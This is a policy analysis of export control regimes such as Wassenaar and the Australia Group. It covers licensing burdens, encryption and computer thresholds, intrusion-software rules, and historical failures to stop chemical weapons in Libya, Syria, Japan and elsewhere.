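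CSIS counted eleven countries that had adopted or announced similar controls, nine in Europe plus Japan and Australia. The exception covered 24 technologies, but a country qualified only for some of them, depending on its own rules. For instance, a country that controlled quantum computers but not chipmaking tools could expect easier access only to the computers.

Separate national lists work badly inside the EU because goods move freely between its members. Valdis Dombrovskis, then a vice-president of the European Commission, pointed out that a company could move an item from a member state that controlled it to one that might not, and export it from there. Exporters could therefore avoid a French control on quantum computers if another member state did not have one.

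The Commission's answer was a new group of entries, numbered in the 500s to set them apart from those the regimes had agreed. According to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* (2025), a law firm's briefing, the update of November 2025 was the first to include items of this kind. Crowell & Moring's *European Commission Revises Dual-Use List* (2025), from another law firm, gives examples:

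- quantum computers
- equipment for extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns on chips
- dry etching and deposition equipment for chipmaking
- specialised scanning electron microscopes
- tools for testing chip wafers at very low temperatures

The 2026 update added more items. AEB's *Check your material master* (2026), a guide from a maker of export software, mentions equipment for depositing molybdenum and ruthenium, equipment for cleaning single wafers, and a longer list of integrated circuits.

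The Commission adds the additional items under its delegated power to keep the EU list in line with the regimes. It describes them as commitments that member states have undertaken "as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", even though Wassenaar as a whole has not adopted them. Cyprus belongs to the EU but not to Wassenaar, so its exporters must follow controls based on commitments that Cyprus did not make there.

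### The case for the workaround, and the objections

Supporters of plurilateral controls can argue that a government shouldn't have to let Russia decide which goods it sells. Wassenaar's rules allow this, since members reserve the right in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Compendium of Best Practice Documents* (2018) to restrict exports for other reasons of public policy, provided they take the regime's principles into account. Experts had also already discussed the technologies in Vienna, so governments didn't have to start from nothing. For that reason VDMA, which represents more than 3,600 European engineering companies, asked members to apply the proposals they had discussed, whatever Russia did.

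Companies were less happy about the period when each country wrote its own rules. The American Chamber of Commerce in the EU pointed out that smaller firms struggled with conflicting national requirements. The 500-series entries solve much of that problem within Europe, but a firm that also exports from Japan, Canada or the United States still has to deal with each country's separate list.

Fewer countries may also follow the new controls. Taiwan, Singapore and Israel are not members of Wassenaar but apply similar lists. *General Debate Statement* (Molnár, 2026), delivered by the head of Wassenaar's secretariat, describes the lists as "a public good" and mentions regular discussions with 45 non-member countries. A government that copies Wassenaar's list can say that it is following an international standard that Russia, India and South Africa have also accepted, which it can't say of a list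 written by the United States and its allies. If fewer countries apply a control, chip smugglers have more places to buy from.

SIPRI is most worried about the loss of legitimacy. Members justify the regimes' lists by common security concerns, but a control aimed at one rival is easier to dismiss as economic warfare. European governments have been wary of a new regime partly because China might see itself as the target.

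China has used this suspicion at the United Nations. In 2021, 2022 and 2024 the General Assembly passed Chinese-sponsored resolutions on "peaceful uses" of technology, which complain of undue restrictions on developing countries. No member of the Australia Group voted for any of them. Kazakhstan, then the only non-member to have formally pledged to follow the Group's rules, voted for all three. Brockmann attributes the resolutions' wide support to old grievances about sanctions, licence refusals and export controls, so the votes can't be attributed to opposition to plurilateral lists alone.

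### American withdrawal and Chinese imitation

The workaround depends heavily on the United States, whose commitment has weakened. In March 2025 the Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and sharply cut staff-level contact with foreign governments. The United States remains in the regime, and members still agreed on new lists that December. But the licence exception requires American officials to judge whether another country's controls are equivalent to their own, which is hard without talking to that country's officials. SIPRI also notes that the Trump administration has used export controls as leverage in trade talks with China. The United States could therefore give up a control in a trade deal after an ally had adopted it for security reasons.

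Congress has considered the MATCH Act, a bill intended to align partner countries' controls on chipmaking equipment with American ones. Some American observers doubt that this can work unless the government resumes negotiations with those partners.

China has built its own export control system while criticising those of others. Its Export Control Law of 2020 brought together scattered rules and moved its lists closer to the regimes'. Since 2023 China has also controlled a growing range of critical minerals and the technology for processing them. The regimes also list some of these minerals, but only above technical thresholds such as a given purity. SIPRI finds that China's controls aren't limited to items above those thresholds, and that they also cover materials other countries don't generally regard as dual-use.

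Many of China's methods resemble American ones. China now has a list of foreign companies that have failed to cooperate with its end-user checks. It also claims authority over Chinese-origin goods that a foreign company re-exports, a claim it strongly criticised when the United States made it. In 2025 it put more than 50 foreign entities on its Unreliable Entity List, up from four in 2024.

Some of the measures are openly retaliatory. In December 2024 China prohibited exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and in January 2026 it banned all dual-use exports to military users in Japan. European importers have complained that even ordinary licences involve long delays and requests for detailed information, including photographs of their production lines.

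The timing of China's controls only partly supports the argument, which critics of the workaround could make, that controls outside the regimes invite imitation. China passed its export control law in 2020 and began its mineral controls in 2023, before France and the others adopted their national lists in 2024. SIPRI connects China's measures mainly with American restrictions on technology transfers, which had been widening since 2018, and with later tariffs. Parallel controls that apply to all destinations and draw on work done in Wassenaar are milder than an embargo on one country's chip industry, though Chinese officials may see little difference.

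### What like-mindedness is worth

The two regimes are unusually comparable. Of the 42 states in each, 40 belong to both. Cyprus and Iceland are only in the Australia Group, while Russia and South Africa are only in Wassenaar. Both regimes decide by consensus, and the same governments pay for the experts and write the national laws. If Wassenaar deadlocks where the Australia Group doesn't, Russia is an obvious possible cause.

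Results since 2022 have matched that expectation. Brockmann judges that the Australia Group has agreed on list changes more consistently than any other regime. Wassenaar has maintained its lists but failed to agree on several additions that many members cared about most.

Other differences could explain part of the gap. Every member of the Australia Group has joined the treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons. Wassenaar covers technology for conventional arms, which its members make, buy and sell. Its lists also affect some of the world's most valuable industries. *Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement* (Evans, 2009) describes a continual contest between people who want to control dual-use technology and people who want to sell it. Even without Russia, a proposal on advanced chips would probably be harder to agree on than one on diethylamine.

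The regimes are also run differently. Australia permanently chairs the Australia Group and supplies its secretariat, so one country can pursue an initiative for years. Wassenaar's plenary chair changes every year. The Australia Group can adopt a change between meetings if no member objects, whereas Wassenaar normally adopts list changes at its December plenary.

The missile and nuclear regimes help separate these explanations. They deal with weapons of mass destruction, as the Australia Group does, but Russia belongs to both and has vetoed new entries there too. So the subject matter can't account for all of Wassenaar's trouble. Russia's membership alone can't either, since Russia has belonged to Wassenaar from the beginning and the regime still updated its lists for many years. The vetoes became a serious problem when Russia's relations with most other members collapsed. If existing members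 stop being like-minded, the consensus rule leaves a regime with no remedy.

Brockmann finds no major reform of the Australia Group in the ten years to 2025, although its members are like-minded and some analysts had expected more from it. The diethylamine control took sixteen months to reach American exporters, even though no hostile state had opposed it. Having like-minded members removes one obstacle, but national bureaucracies, commercial worries and technical uncertainty remain.

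The Group has also stayed small. Only Mexico and India have joined since 2007. In 2025 Albania and Montenegro declared that they would follow its rules without joining, the first countries to do so since Kazakhstan in 2015. Neither is a supplier on the scale of Russia or China. SIPRI suggests that the regimes could review China's old membership applications, in the hope of drawing its controls back towards the common lists. Under the consensus rule, admission would also give China a veto over every later entry.

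## What the lists cost research and trade

Partitioned governance is meant to leave everything outside the listed domains under ordinary rules. Measured by value of trade, dual-use controls come close to doing so, since licences cover a few per cent of exports and officials refuse few applications. Most of the burden comes from delay, uncertainty, and entries that governments kept on the lists after the technology had become commonplace.

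### Licences, refusals and waiting times

EU member states authorised €77.6 billion of dual-use trade in 2024, equal to 3 per cent of the goods the EU exported, according to the European Commission. The Commission's *Report highlights EU's approach to export controls of dual-use items* (2025) gives a figure of €57.3 billion for 2022. Refusals fell from 831 to 487 over the same period. If all 487 were refusals of licences for a single buyer, about one in 40 applications for that type of licence failed.

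Most listed goods don't need a separate decision for each sale, and the burden of a listing depends heavily on where the customer is. Two-thirds of the EU's 133,470 authorisations and notifications in 2024 fell under EU general licences, which let a firm ship eligible goods if it meets standard conditions. Nearly all of that trade went to ten close partners, such as Japan and the United States. Britain introduced a similar licence for low-risk destinations in June 2026, according to *UK introduces new Open General Export Licence for dual-use items*, a briefing by the law firm Baker McKenzie.

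The American share is smaller. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023* puts exports under its licences at $8.5 billion, or 0.4 per cent of all American exports, with another 0.9 per cent under licence exceptions. The Bureau approved 85 per cent of applications, returned 13 per cent without a decision and refused 2 per cent. *BIS Best Data Practices*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that these rates understate the effect of the controls because a firm that expects a refusal usually doesn't apply.

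American decisions have become much slower:

| Year | Applications processed | Average days |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | About 31,000 | 23 |
| Fiscal 2020 | 37,895 | 23 |
| Fiscal 2023 | 37,943 | 38 |
| 2025 | About 30,500 | 62 |

The first two rows come from the Export Law Blog and Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Enforcement Measures on the Rise*, and the last from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. A rise in applications can't explain the change, because there were fewer in 2025 than in 2014. Staffing may explain some of it. *Export Controls* (2025), by Congress's audit agency, GAO, found that the Bureau's licensing side had 217 posts in 2013 and 218 in 2024, while controls on Russia and closer scrutiny of China added to its work. A 43-day government shutdown also slowed decisions in 2025. The average was still within the law's 90-day benchmark.

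British officials refused 3.6 per cent of individual applications in 2025, according to the UK government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026), which counts military and dual-use goods together. The median decision took 19 or 20 working days, depending on which of two computer systems handled it. Officials decided only about half of cases within 20 working days, short of their 70 per cent target. Performance has since improved a little. The UK government's *Strategic export controls commentary* for early 2026 reports that 92 per cent of applications in the newer system took no more than 60 working days, against a target of 99 per cent.

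British export controls also affect trade in goods that are on no list. Of the 15,010 standard applications that officials closed in 2025, 2,865, almost a fifth, were for goods that turned out not to need a licence. Of the 508 refusals, 194, or 38%, involved unlisted items and rested at least partly on the catch-all control for military end-use.

American firms can ask the Bureau to classify a product before they sell it. In fiscal 2023 an answer took 201 days on average, more than five times as long as a licence.

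### Encryption

Until 1996 the United States controlled most encryption software as a munition, to keep strong ciphers away from foreign governments and other targets of American intelligence. By then, ordinary companies needed the same ciphers to protect email and card payments.

For much of the 1990s, American firms could easily export mass-market encryption software only if its keys were 40 bits or shorter. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles that number. In January 1997, a Berkeley graduate student found one such key in three and a half hours using about 250 university workstations. Netscape had to offer a version of its browser with weaker encryption abroad, while foreign competitors could sell strong encryption wherever their own governments allowed it.

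The control also applied to academic research. The State Department told Daniel Bernstein, another Berkeley graduate student, that he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. He sued in 1995 and won in two courts, but the government changed the rules before the courts made a final ruling.

Correcting the encryption rules took most of the decade. The United States moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the dual-use list at the end of 1996. In January 2000 it allowed exports of retail products with keys of any length after a single technical review, and that December Wassenaar's members dropped a 64-bit limit on mass-market products. Many browsers and servers continued to support the weak ciphers that the old rules had required for export, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick this software into using them.

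Governments exempted mass-market products but kept information security on the control lists. It still made up 21 per cent of the value of the EU's individual and general authorisations in 2024. In Britain that year, 54 licences for a single exporter of such equipment and software came to £46.9 billion, according to Cooley's *UK Government Unveils 2024 Export Control Trends* (2025), another law firm's briefing. That figure is the value the exporter expected when it applied, and the actual shipments may be worth much less.

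### The computer threshold

Governments controlled fast computers because weapons designers and codebreakers used them, but ordinary machines soon reached the speeds the lists specified. In 1996 an American firm needed a licence to sell a computer above 7,000 Mtops (millions of theoretical operations per second) to a civilian buyer in Russia, China or India. In 1999 the limits threatened sales of a desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, and Apple made an advertisement showing it surrounded by tanks. By 2002 the US government had raised the threshold in several steps to 190,000 Mtops, about 27 times the 1996 figure.

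A higher number didn't fix the measure itself, which dated from CoCom and suited newer processor designs badly. In 2006 the United States adopted a replacement agreed in Wassenaar, called adjusted peak performance. It works as follows:

1. For each processor, find R, the number of calculations per second on 64-bit numbers, in trillions.
2. Multiply R by a weight W, which is 0.9 for the vector processors typical of traditional supercomputers and 0.3 for other processors.
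3. Add up the results for all the processors in the machine.

If a server has one 64-core processor, and each core does 16 such calculations per cycle at three billion cycles a second, its R is about 3.07. With a weight of 0.3, it scores 0.92. The server would have needed a licence in 2006, when the threshold was 0.75. By the early 2020s the threshold was 70, and the same server's score was little more than 1 per cent of it.

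Wassenaar's members have thus been fairly good at raising the threshold, but they took more than a decade to replace the measure it was based on. In the meantime, a buyer could get similar performance by connecting many uncontrolled machines, so licensing business computers improved security less than the threshold suggested. The United States has since added separate controls on advanced chips. The latest, dated 16 November 2026, also covers some remote access to computing power, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a briefing from the law firm Wiley.

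### Intrusion software

In December 2013 Wassenaar's members added an entry aimed at companies that sold spyware to repressive governments. The best-known products were the Gamma Group's FinFisher and those of the Italian firm Hacking Team. The drafters defined intrusion software as software designed to evade monitoring tools or defeat a device's protections, and then to extract or change data or make a program run instructions from outside. They controlled the systems for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with such software, and the know-how for developing it, but not the software itself.

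The definition fits spyware, but it also fits the code a security researcher writes to prove that a flaw is real. A researcher who emailed a foreign software company to explain exactly how to exploit its product might therefore be exporting controlled know-how through an intangible transfer. Waiting for a licence would leave the flaw unfixed for longer.

The American government published a draft rule in May 2015 and received more than 260 comments, most of them critical. Google warned that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. The same year, Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo, where researchers win prizes for revealing flaws, because it was unsure how the Japanese rules would apply. The United States abandoned its draft and asked the other members to renegotiate.

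In December 2017, four years after adopting the entry, members exempted know-how exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. They also changed the wording that covered systems that operate or communicate with intrusion software, limiting it to systems for command and control. The American version took effect only in March 2022.

The revision shows that the researchers were right about the wording. It is less clear how much work the original text would have stopped, because the American draft never came into force. The entry did let governments restrict sales by some of its intended targets. Italy revoked Hacking Team's broad export licence in 2016, so the firm had to seek approval for individual sales outside the EU. In 2024, EU governments issued 293 authorisations and 13 refusals for cyber-surveillance items of all kinds, most of them telephone interception systems.

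### The dispute over peaceful uses

Many developing states object to the lists as a whole because, they say, a club of suppliers decides in private what everyone else may buy. Brockmann recounts that non-aligned states argued, even before the Chemical Weapons Convention was complete, that its Article XI, on economic and technical development, would rule out barriers to trade in chemicals. They have made a similar argument under Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention.

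China revived the argument with three UN General Assembly resolutions titled "Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security". Even the Australia Group's members did not all vote the same way. India abstained all three times, and Argentina abstained twice before voting against the 2024 text.

The complaint about procedure is fair, because countries without a seat often apply the lists and the deliberations are confidential. The claim that the regimes deny technology to outsiders is harder to assess. China itself was the largest destination for the EU's individual licences in 2024, with €9.6 billion, or 36 per cent of the total, but Cooley notes that most British refusals that year concerned exports to China.

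Participants reply that controls make trade possible. A supplier is more willing to sell a sensitive machine to a country that will stop the buyer from passing it on. Brockmann cites a growing body of research suggesting that states that adopted full controls became more trusted partners in advanced technology. That is plausible, but a country may adopt controls because its high-tech trade is already growing, which would produce the same pattern.

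India and Mexico are the participants' best examples. According to SIPRI, both were once sceptical because they feared the regimes were blocking transfers of advanced technology, but both later joined. They may have been persuaded, or may have preferred to have a vote. The stated reward for states that only pledge to follow the Australia Group's rules is little more than a vague promise of extra information.

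### Evidence on lost sales and delayed research

The recent evidence on trade comes largely from companies with an interest in looser rules. In *Stagnated American Export Licensing Regime Eroding Competitiveness With China*, the US-China Business Council (USCBC) reports its July 2026 survey, in which 31 firms described delays of months and lost sales. Khalid's *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (2026) reports that 82 per cent of firms with products held up in review said a Chinese or other non-American supplier could take the order. In a larger USCBC survey, American export controls and sanctions had affected nearly half of the 175 respondents, according to Seth's *US firms pay price for Trump's China tariffs, export controls, study finds*.

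CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* also drew 31 responses, from American technology and semiconductor firms, which reported that reviews took much longer than the statutory guidelines. This is consistent with the official average of 62 days, which includes many easy cases, because these firms sell some of the most contested goods. But the surveys mostly measure the effects of American policy towards China, which goes far beyond the regimes' lists, so they provide little evidence about the burden of listing reactors or lathes.

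A 2024 paper by Matteo Crosignani and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York uses company data rather than opinions. After the United States restricted sales to particular Chinese firms, their American suppliers became more likely to drop other Chinese customers too, including unrestricted ones. The suppliers lost about $130 billion in market value. The dropped customers are the clearest sign that a control can discourage trade it doesn't cover, although this evidence too concerns lists of buyers rather than goods.

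The evidence on how the lists affect research comes mostly from individual cases. In 2012 the Dutch government required the virologist Ron Fouchier to get an export licence before sending a journal his paper on making H5N1 bird flu transmissible between ferrets. He got the licence within days, but his employer went to court over whether he had needed one, and the case lasted until 2015. The exemptions for basic research and published information should protect most scientists, but their limits are uncertain, and nobody records the papers and collaborations that researchers give up because of that uncertainty.

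### Why entries are hard to remove

A government can add a national control at any time, as France did with quantum computers in 2024. But dropping a control that is on the common list would depart from what it agreed with the other members, and removing the entry from that list requires consensus, so any one member can block it.

Officials also have more to fear from removing an item than from keeping it. If they take a sensor off the list and it turns up in a missile, critics will know who to blame. When a firm loses a customer because the sensor stayed on the list, the loss doesn't appear in official records, especially if the firm never applied for a licence.

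Legislators sometimes also make the lists harder to update. In 1997 Congress required the president to report to it and then wait 180 days before raising the computer threshold, although a new processor could then make the threshold obsolete within months. Congress cut the wait to 60 days in 2000.

Items do get removed from the lists, usually when they have lost their military value and nobody objects, as with the underwater lights that Wassenaar decontrolled in December 2025. Entries on the regimes' lists normally have no end date. An expiry date would make removal easier, because a control's supporters would have to argue for keeping it. By its own count, the Bureau of Industry and Security identified 46 emerging and foundational technologies for control between 2018 and September 2023. Forty-five of the controls were multilateral. The only unilateral one, on software for analysing satellite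 images automatically, was temporary and lapsed in January 2023.

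## Where controls on weapons chemicals have failed

Since the Australia Group first met in 1985, several governments and one religious sect have made or used chemical weapons. Controls failed to stop them in five different ways:

- The goods were on no list.
- The goods were on a list, but officials licensed a sale they should have refused.
- A seller shipped without the licence that the law required.
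- The buyer got everything at home, so there was no export to license.
- A state relied on its own industry and hid the results from inspectors.

### Libya's plant at Rabta

In the late 1980s Libya built a chemical weapons plant at Rabta, south-west of Tripoli, largely with West German equipment. The main supplier, Imhausen-Chemie, described the project as a drug factory called Pharma 150 and drew up paperwork for a site in Hong Kong. At the time, members of the Australia Group had agreed to control only chemicals. They had no common list of equipment until the early 1990s, so in many countries Libya's agents could buy the parts of a chemical plant without a licence.

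West Germany had some national controls on chemical plants, but Imhausen evaded them. The government at first doubted American warnings about the firm. The case became a public scandal when *The New York Times* named Imhausen on 1 January 1989. In June 1990, after the Rabta plant had already produced mustard gas, a court sentenced the firm's head to five years in prison for tax evasion and export offences.

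American officials estimated that Libya had made at least 100 tonnes of chemical agents, but it declared about 25 tonnes of mustard gas when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2004. Concealment explains a small part of the gap. The government that replaced Muammar Gaddafi in 2011 found and declared several hundred mustard-filled munitions that he had kept back.

Syria also benefited from the weak controls of the 1980s. In July 2014 the British foreign secretary, William Hague, told Parliament that British companies had sold Syria several hundred tonnes of chemicals between 1983 and 1986, and that Syria had probably used them to make nerve agents.

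### Licensed sales to Syria

By the 2000s the Australia Group's list was much fuller. Many governments suspected that Syria, which was still outside the Convention, had chemical weapons, but some of them still approved exports of listed chemicals to Syrian buyers. Germany approved about 360 tonnes between 1998 and 2011. When the figures came out in 2013, the German government said that the stated civilian uses had been plausible and that it had no sign of misuse. Britain approved about four tonnes of sodium fluoride for toothpaste between 2004 and 2010.

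The hardest of these decisions to defend came in January 2012, ten months into the Syrian uprising, when British officials licensed the export of sodium fluoride and potassium fluoride to a company that said it would use them to finish aluminium. Even if the company was honest, the Syrian government, which was attacking its own cities, could have taken the chemicals from it. Officials revoked the licences in July, after new EU sanctions and before the exporter had shipped anything. Members of Parliament later criticised the approval.

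No public evidence ties any of these licensed shipments to a Syrian weapon, so they are better evidence of poor judgment than of diversion.

### The Belgian shipments

Isopropanol, or rubbing alcohol, is on neither the Australia Group's precursor list nor the Convention's schedules. It is an ingredient of disinfectants and varnish, but it can also be used to make sarin, as Euronews' *Three Belgian companies summoned in court for chemicals exports to Syria* (2018) explains. In 2013 the EU began to require a licence to sell it to Syria.

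Three companies in the Antwerp area kept exporting a sarin precursor without the required licence. They shipped 96 tonnes of it to Syria, according to Bellingcat's *Belgium Illegally Shipped 96 Tonnes of Sarin Precursor to Syria* (2018). The New Arab's *Belgian firms face prosecution over chemical exports Syria* puts the total for Syria and Lebanon at 168 tonnes between mid-2014 and the end of 2016, and reports that the case covered 24 shipments, some of which contained other chemicals. The companies said that they had not known the rules had changed and that they were selling to private makers of paint and varnish.

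An Antwerp court convicted all three in February 2019. The fines listed in *Belgium* (2019), a note by the law firm Duane Morris, add up to about €920,000, but the court suspended all but €200,000. One manager received a suspended four-month sentence and another a 12-month sentence.

Nobody has shown that the isopropanol reached a weapons plant. The prosecution was based on the missing licences, which are far easier to prove than a customer's intentions. Even so, the shipments went on for about two and a half years. The companies' excuse is plausible, since a trader who checked only the general control list would have missed a rule that applied to one country.

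### Aum Shinrikyo

Export controls do not cover sales within a country. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect whose members included trained scientists, bought its chemicals from Japanese suppliers through front companies. Japan had belonged to the Australia Group since 1985 and required licences to export precursors, but buyers in Japan did not need a licence, and no Japanese law prohibited making sarin.

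The sect planned a plant to produce about 70 tonnes of sarin. The plant never ran as intended, and the sect made only a tiny fraction of that amount. Members released sarin in the city of Matsumoto on 27 June 1994, killing eight people, and on the Tokyo underground on 20 March 1995, killing at least 13 and injuring thousands.

The authorities had some warning. Villagers complained of fumes from the sect's compound in July 1994, and that autumn investigators found a chemical trace of sarin in soil nearby. A newspaper reported the finding on 1 January 1995. Police were preparing to raid the compound when the sect attacked Tokyo.

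Japan outlawed sarin in April 1995, and in 2018 it executed 13 members of Aum Shinrikyo. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect two years after the sect's Tokyo attack and requires every member to have such a law. A similar buyer could still go undeclared under the Convention today, because a front company that only bought a Schedule 3 precursor would have nothing to report.

### Syria's hidden stockpile

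Syria joined the Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) confirms that all the declared chemicals that left the country in 2014 have been destroyed, as have all 27 declared production facilities.

Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons was incomplete, and OPCW staff raised 26 issues about it from 2014 onwards. They depended on Bashar al-Assad's officials for access and documents, and made little progress until rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. By May 2026 only seven of the issues had been resolved. The other 19 involved large quantities of chemical warfare agents and munitions that Syria might not have declared or that inspectors could not verify.

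Syria's new government let OPCW inspectors in. Besides the 26 sites Syria had declared, the OPCW had information about more than 100 others that might have been involved in the chemical weapons programme. By late May 2026 its teams had visited more than 20 sites. At several undeclared ones they found dozens of bombs and rockets, along with chemicals and equipment that still had to be analysed. Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, according to UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Samples from buried barrels elsewhere contained two chemical warfare agents.

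Fernando Arias, then head of the OPCW, said the find confirmed that the Assad government had withheld information and tried to mislead inspectors (quoted in Arab News, *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*).

In August 2026 an OPCW team verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions destroyed in Syria under its supervision since 2014. The bombs were in the treaty's third category of weapons, which covers unfilled munitions and other equipment (Reuters, *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons*, 2026). By then Syria had also found another production facility and a chemical used to make nerve agents, and was holding 18 suspects.

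Nobody may ever know the full extent of Syria's chemical weapons programme. In the Aleppo area, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site that Syria had reported to the OPCW, and the army opened an investigation. Israel has bombed known chemical weapons sites, which may have destroyed evidence as well as weapons. Flatoff (2026) reports in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* that the government has handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents, but that its envoy to the OPCW doesn't expect a completely accurate declaration.

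Libya and Syria are uncomfortable precedents for verification. In both countries inspectors saw the hidden weapons only after a change of government.

### The Novichok poisonings

Russia has had no such change of government, so outsiders know much less about its programme. The OPCW confirmed in September 2017 that Russia had finished destroying its declared stockpile of about 40,000 tonnes. Five months later somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury with a Novichok nerve agent that no state had declared.

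Britain told the OPCW's Executive Council that Russia had either used the agent or lost control of it. Either way, Britain said, Russia had failed for many years to declare a programme dating from the 1970s. Russia rejected the accusation. The OPCW's tests, which Kelle describes, identified the poison but not who had made or used it.

A British public inquiry into the death of Dawn Sturgess, who was killed by nerve agent from a discarded perfume bottle, concluded in December 2025 that President Putin must have authorised the attack on Sergei Skripal. Laboratories confirmed that the poison used on Alexei Navalny in August 2020 was a nerve agent of the same general kind. Russia denies responsibility for both attacks.

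### Chlorine, tear gas and chloropicrin

Syria kept using chemical weapons after its declared stockpile was gone, mostly by dropping chlorine cylinders from helicopters. The Global Public Policy Institute, a Berlin research centre, counted 336 chemical attacks in the war up to early 2019 and attributed nearly all of them to the government. The OPCW has investigated far fewer, but in greater depth. In January 2023 its investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped two chlorine cylinders on the town of Douma on 7 April 2018, killing 43 people.

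In Ukraine, the confirmed chemical is CS, a tear gas commonly used for riot control. Three OPCW reports in 2024 and 2025 describe it in samples from trenches on the Ukrainian side of the front, but the OPCW did not say who had used it. The Australia Group nevertheless treats the use of riot control agents against Ukraine as confirmed, a reasonable inference from where the samples were taken. In May 2024 the United States accused Russia of using chloropicrin, which is far more dangerous, and Dutch intelligence later agreed, but in June 2026 the Group still called that use "alleged".

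The evidence about Sudan is weaker again. allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026) sets out the main accusations, which concern the army's conduct in its war with the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group:

- The broadcaster France 24 reported that aircraft had dropped chlorine barrels on a military base on 5 September 2024 and on the Al-Jaili oil refinery on 13 September.
- Former OPCW officials interviewed eight witnesses in Nairobi for a report published in September 2026. Two witnesses said that about 20 refinery workers had developed breathing problems. The team found the accounts credible but could not identify the substance or conclude that it was a weapon.
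- *The Washington Post* published documents the same month that pointed to 290 chemical munitions and to chlorine imported for civilian use. Middle Eastern security officials had supplied them.

The experts the *Post* consulted found the documents credible, but said that proof would require access to the sites and physical evidence. Some Middle Eastern governments have taken sides in the war, which is another reason for caution. The United States imposed sanctions in May 2025 without waiting for an international finding, according to Kagonye, in *Sudan war*. Sudan denies using chemical weapons. SUNA, the Sudanese state news agency, reports in *East Africa* (2026) that a national committee has begun to check the allegations. An inquiry by the accused government is unlikely to persuade its critics.

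If the documents are genuine, someone diverted chlorine inside Sudan after an apparently ordinary import. The buyer may have wanted the gas for water treatment when it placed the order, so an exporter could have asked the right questions and received true answers.

### What the OPCW cannot do

The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for challenge inspections to find hidden weapons, but no state has ever requested one, even though Syria under Assad seems to have been an obvious candidate. A government that requests an inspection has to name a site, which may reveal what its intelligence services know. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim to be innocent. In Russia's case, they would have been looking for an amount of poison small enough to fit in a perfume bottle.

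Members have preferred gentler methods. After Salisbury, Russia suggested that Britain use the treaty's formal procedure for asking another state to clarify its conduct. Britain instead invited the OPCW to take samples on British territory, where no Russian official could obstruct the team. For Syria, the OPCW set up special missions to establish whether attacks had happened and to question Syria's declaration. Kelle suggests making such missions part of the OPCW's regular work.

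The OPCW has limited power to identify who carried out a chemical attack. In November 2017, Russia vetoed the renewal of a joint UN and OPCW inquiry into attacks in Syria. The following June, the OPCW's members voted to let it identify those responsible for attacks there. In other countries, it can help identify the attackers only if the state where the attack took place asks.

A finding of guilt may also change little. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining chemical weapons and settle the open questions. Syria took none of the required steps. In April 2021 the members suspended several of its rights, but it still did not comply. The Council adopted a decision on restoring those rights on 9 July 2026, a year and a half after Assad's fall, according to the Qatar Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate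 Syria's Rights* (2026). Sudan will keep its seat on the Council until May 2027, while the Council examines the allegations against Sudan's army.

Funding has become a problem just as access to Syria has improved. Koblentz (2026), in *Chemical Security Is National Security*, warned in October that the United States had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. It had, however, paid about 20 per cent of its dues for the year to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, according to a *Washington Post* report relayed by the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ in *США выплатили 20% от положенных взносов в ОЗХО, пишет WP* (2026).

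By late November the OPCW was short a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, mainly because the United States was behind on its dues. Deutsch (2026) reports in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that the OPCW's new head, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff that operational activities would pause in December. The destruction work in Syria may also have to stop. Dozens of suspected sites there are still unvisited and cylinders are already missing from one, so weapons could disappear during a long pause.

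### Which failures a better list could have prevented

| Case | Would a better list have helped? | What else was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Rabta | Yes, a common equipment list | Honest paperwork and a quicker response to intelligence |
| British sales to Syria, 1983–86 | Yes, an earlier and fuller precursor list | Suspicion of the buyer |
| British licences for Syria, 2012 | No, the chemicals were listed | Better judgment |
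| Belgian isopropanol | No, the EU already required a licence | Customs checks and better-informed sellers |
| Aum Shinrikyo | Only a list covering domestic sales | A law against making sarin, and faster police work |
| Syria's hidden stockpile | No | Access to sites and documents |
| Novichok poisonings | Hardly | Evidence of the secret programme |
| Chlorine and tear gas attacks | No | A way to restrain the governments responsible |

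The clearest cases for a better list date from the 1980s, and the Australia Group has since filled the worst gaps. An equipment list would probably have made Rabta slower and more expensive to build, but might not have stopped it, since Imhausen was willing to lie about the destination. For chemicals sold domestically, governments could copy the EU's rules on ingredients for home-made explosives, which require sellers to report suspicious purchases. Such a rule might have exposed Aum Shinrikyo's front companies if the sellers had found their orders suspicious.

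Most of the later failures have been in enforcement and politics. For example, adding chlorine to a schedule would not have stopped a government from dropping it on its own citizens.

### Evidence of success

The Convention's greatest achievement is the destruction of all declared chemical weapons. Eight states declared a total of 72,304 tonnes and destroyed all of it under OPCW inspection, with the United States finishing last in July 2023. Export controls contributed little to this, since most of the total belonged to Russia and the United States, which had made their own weapons.

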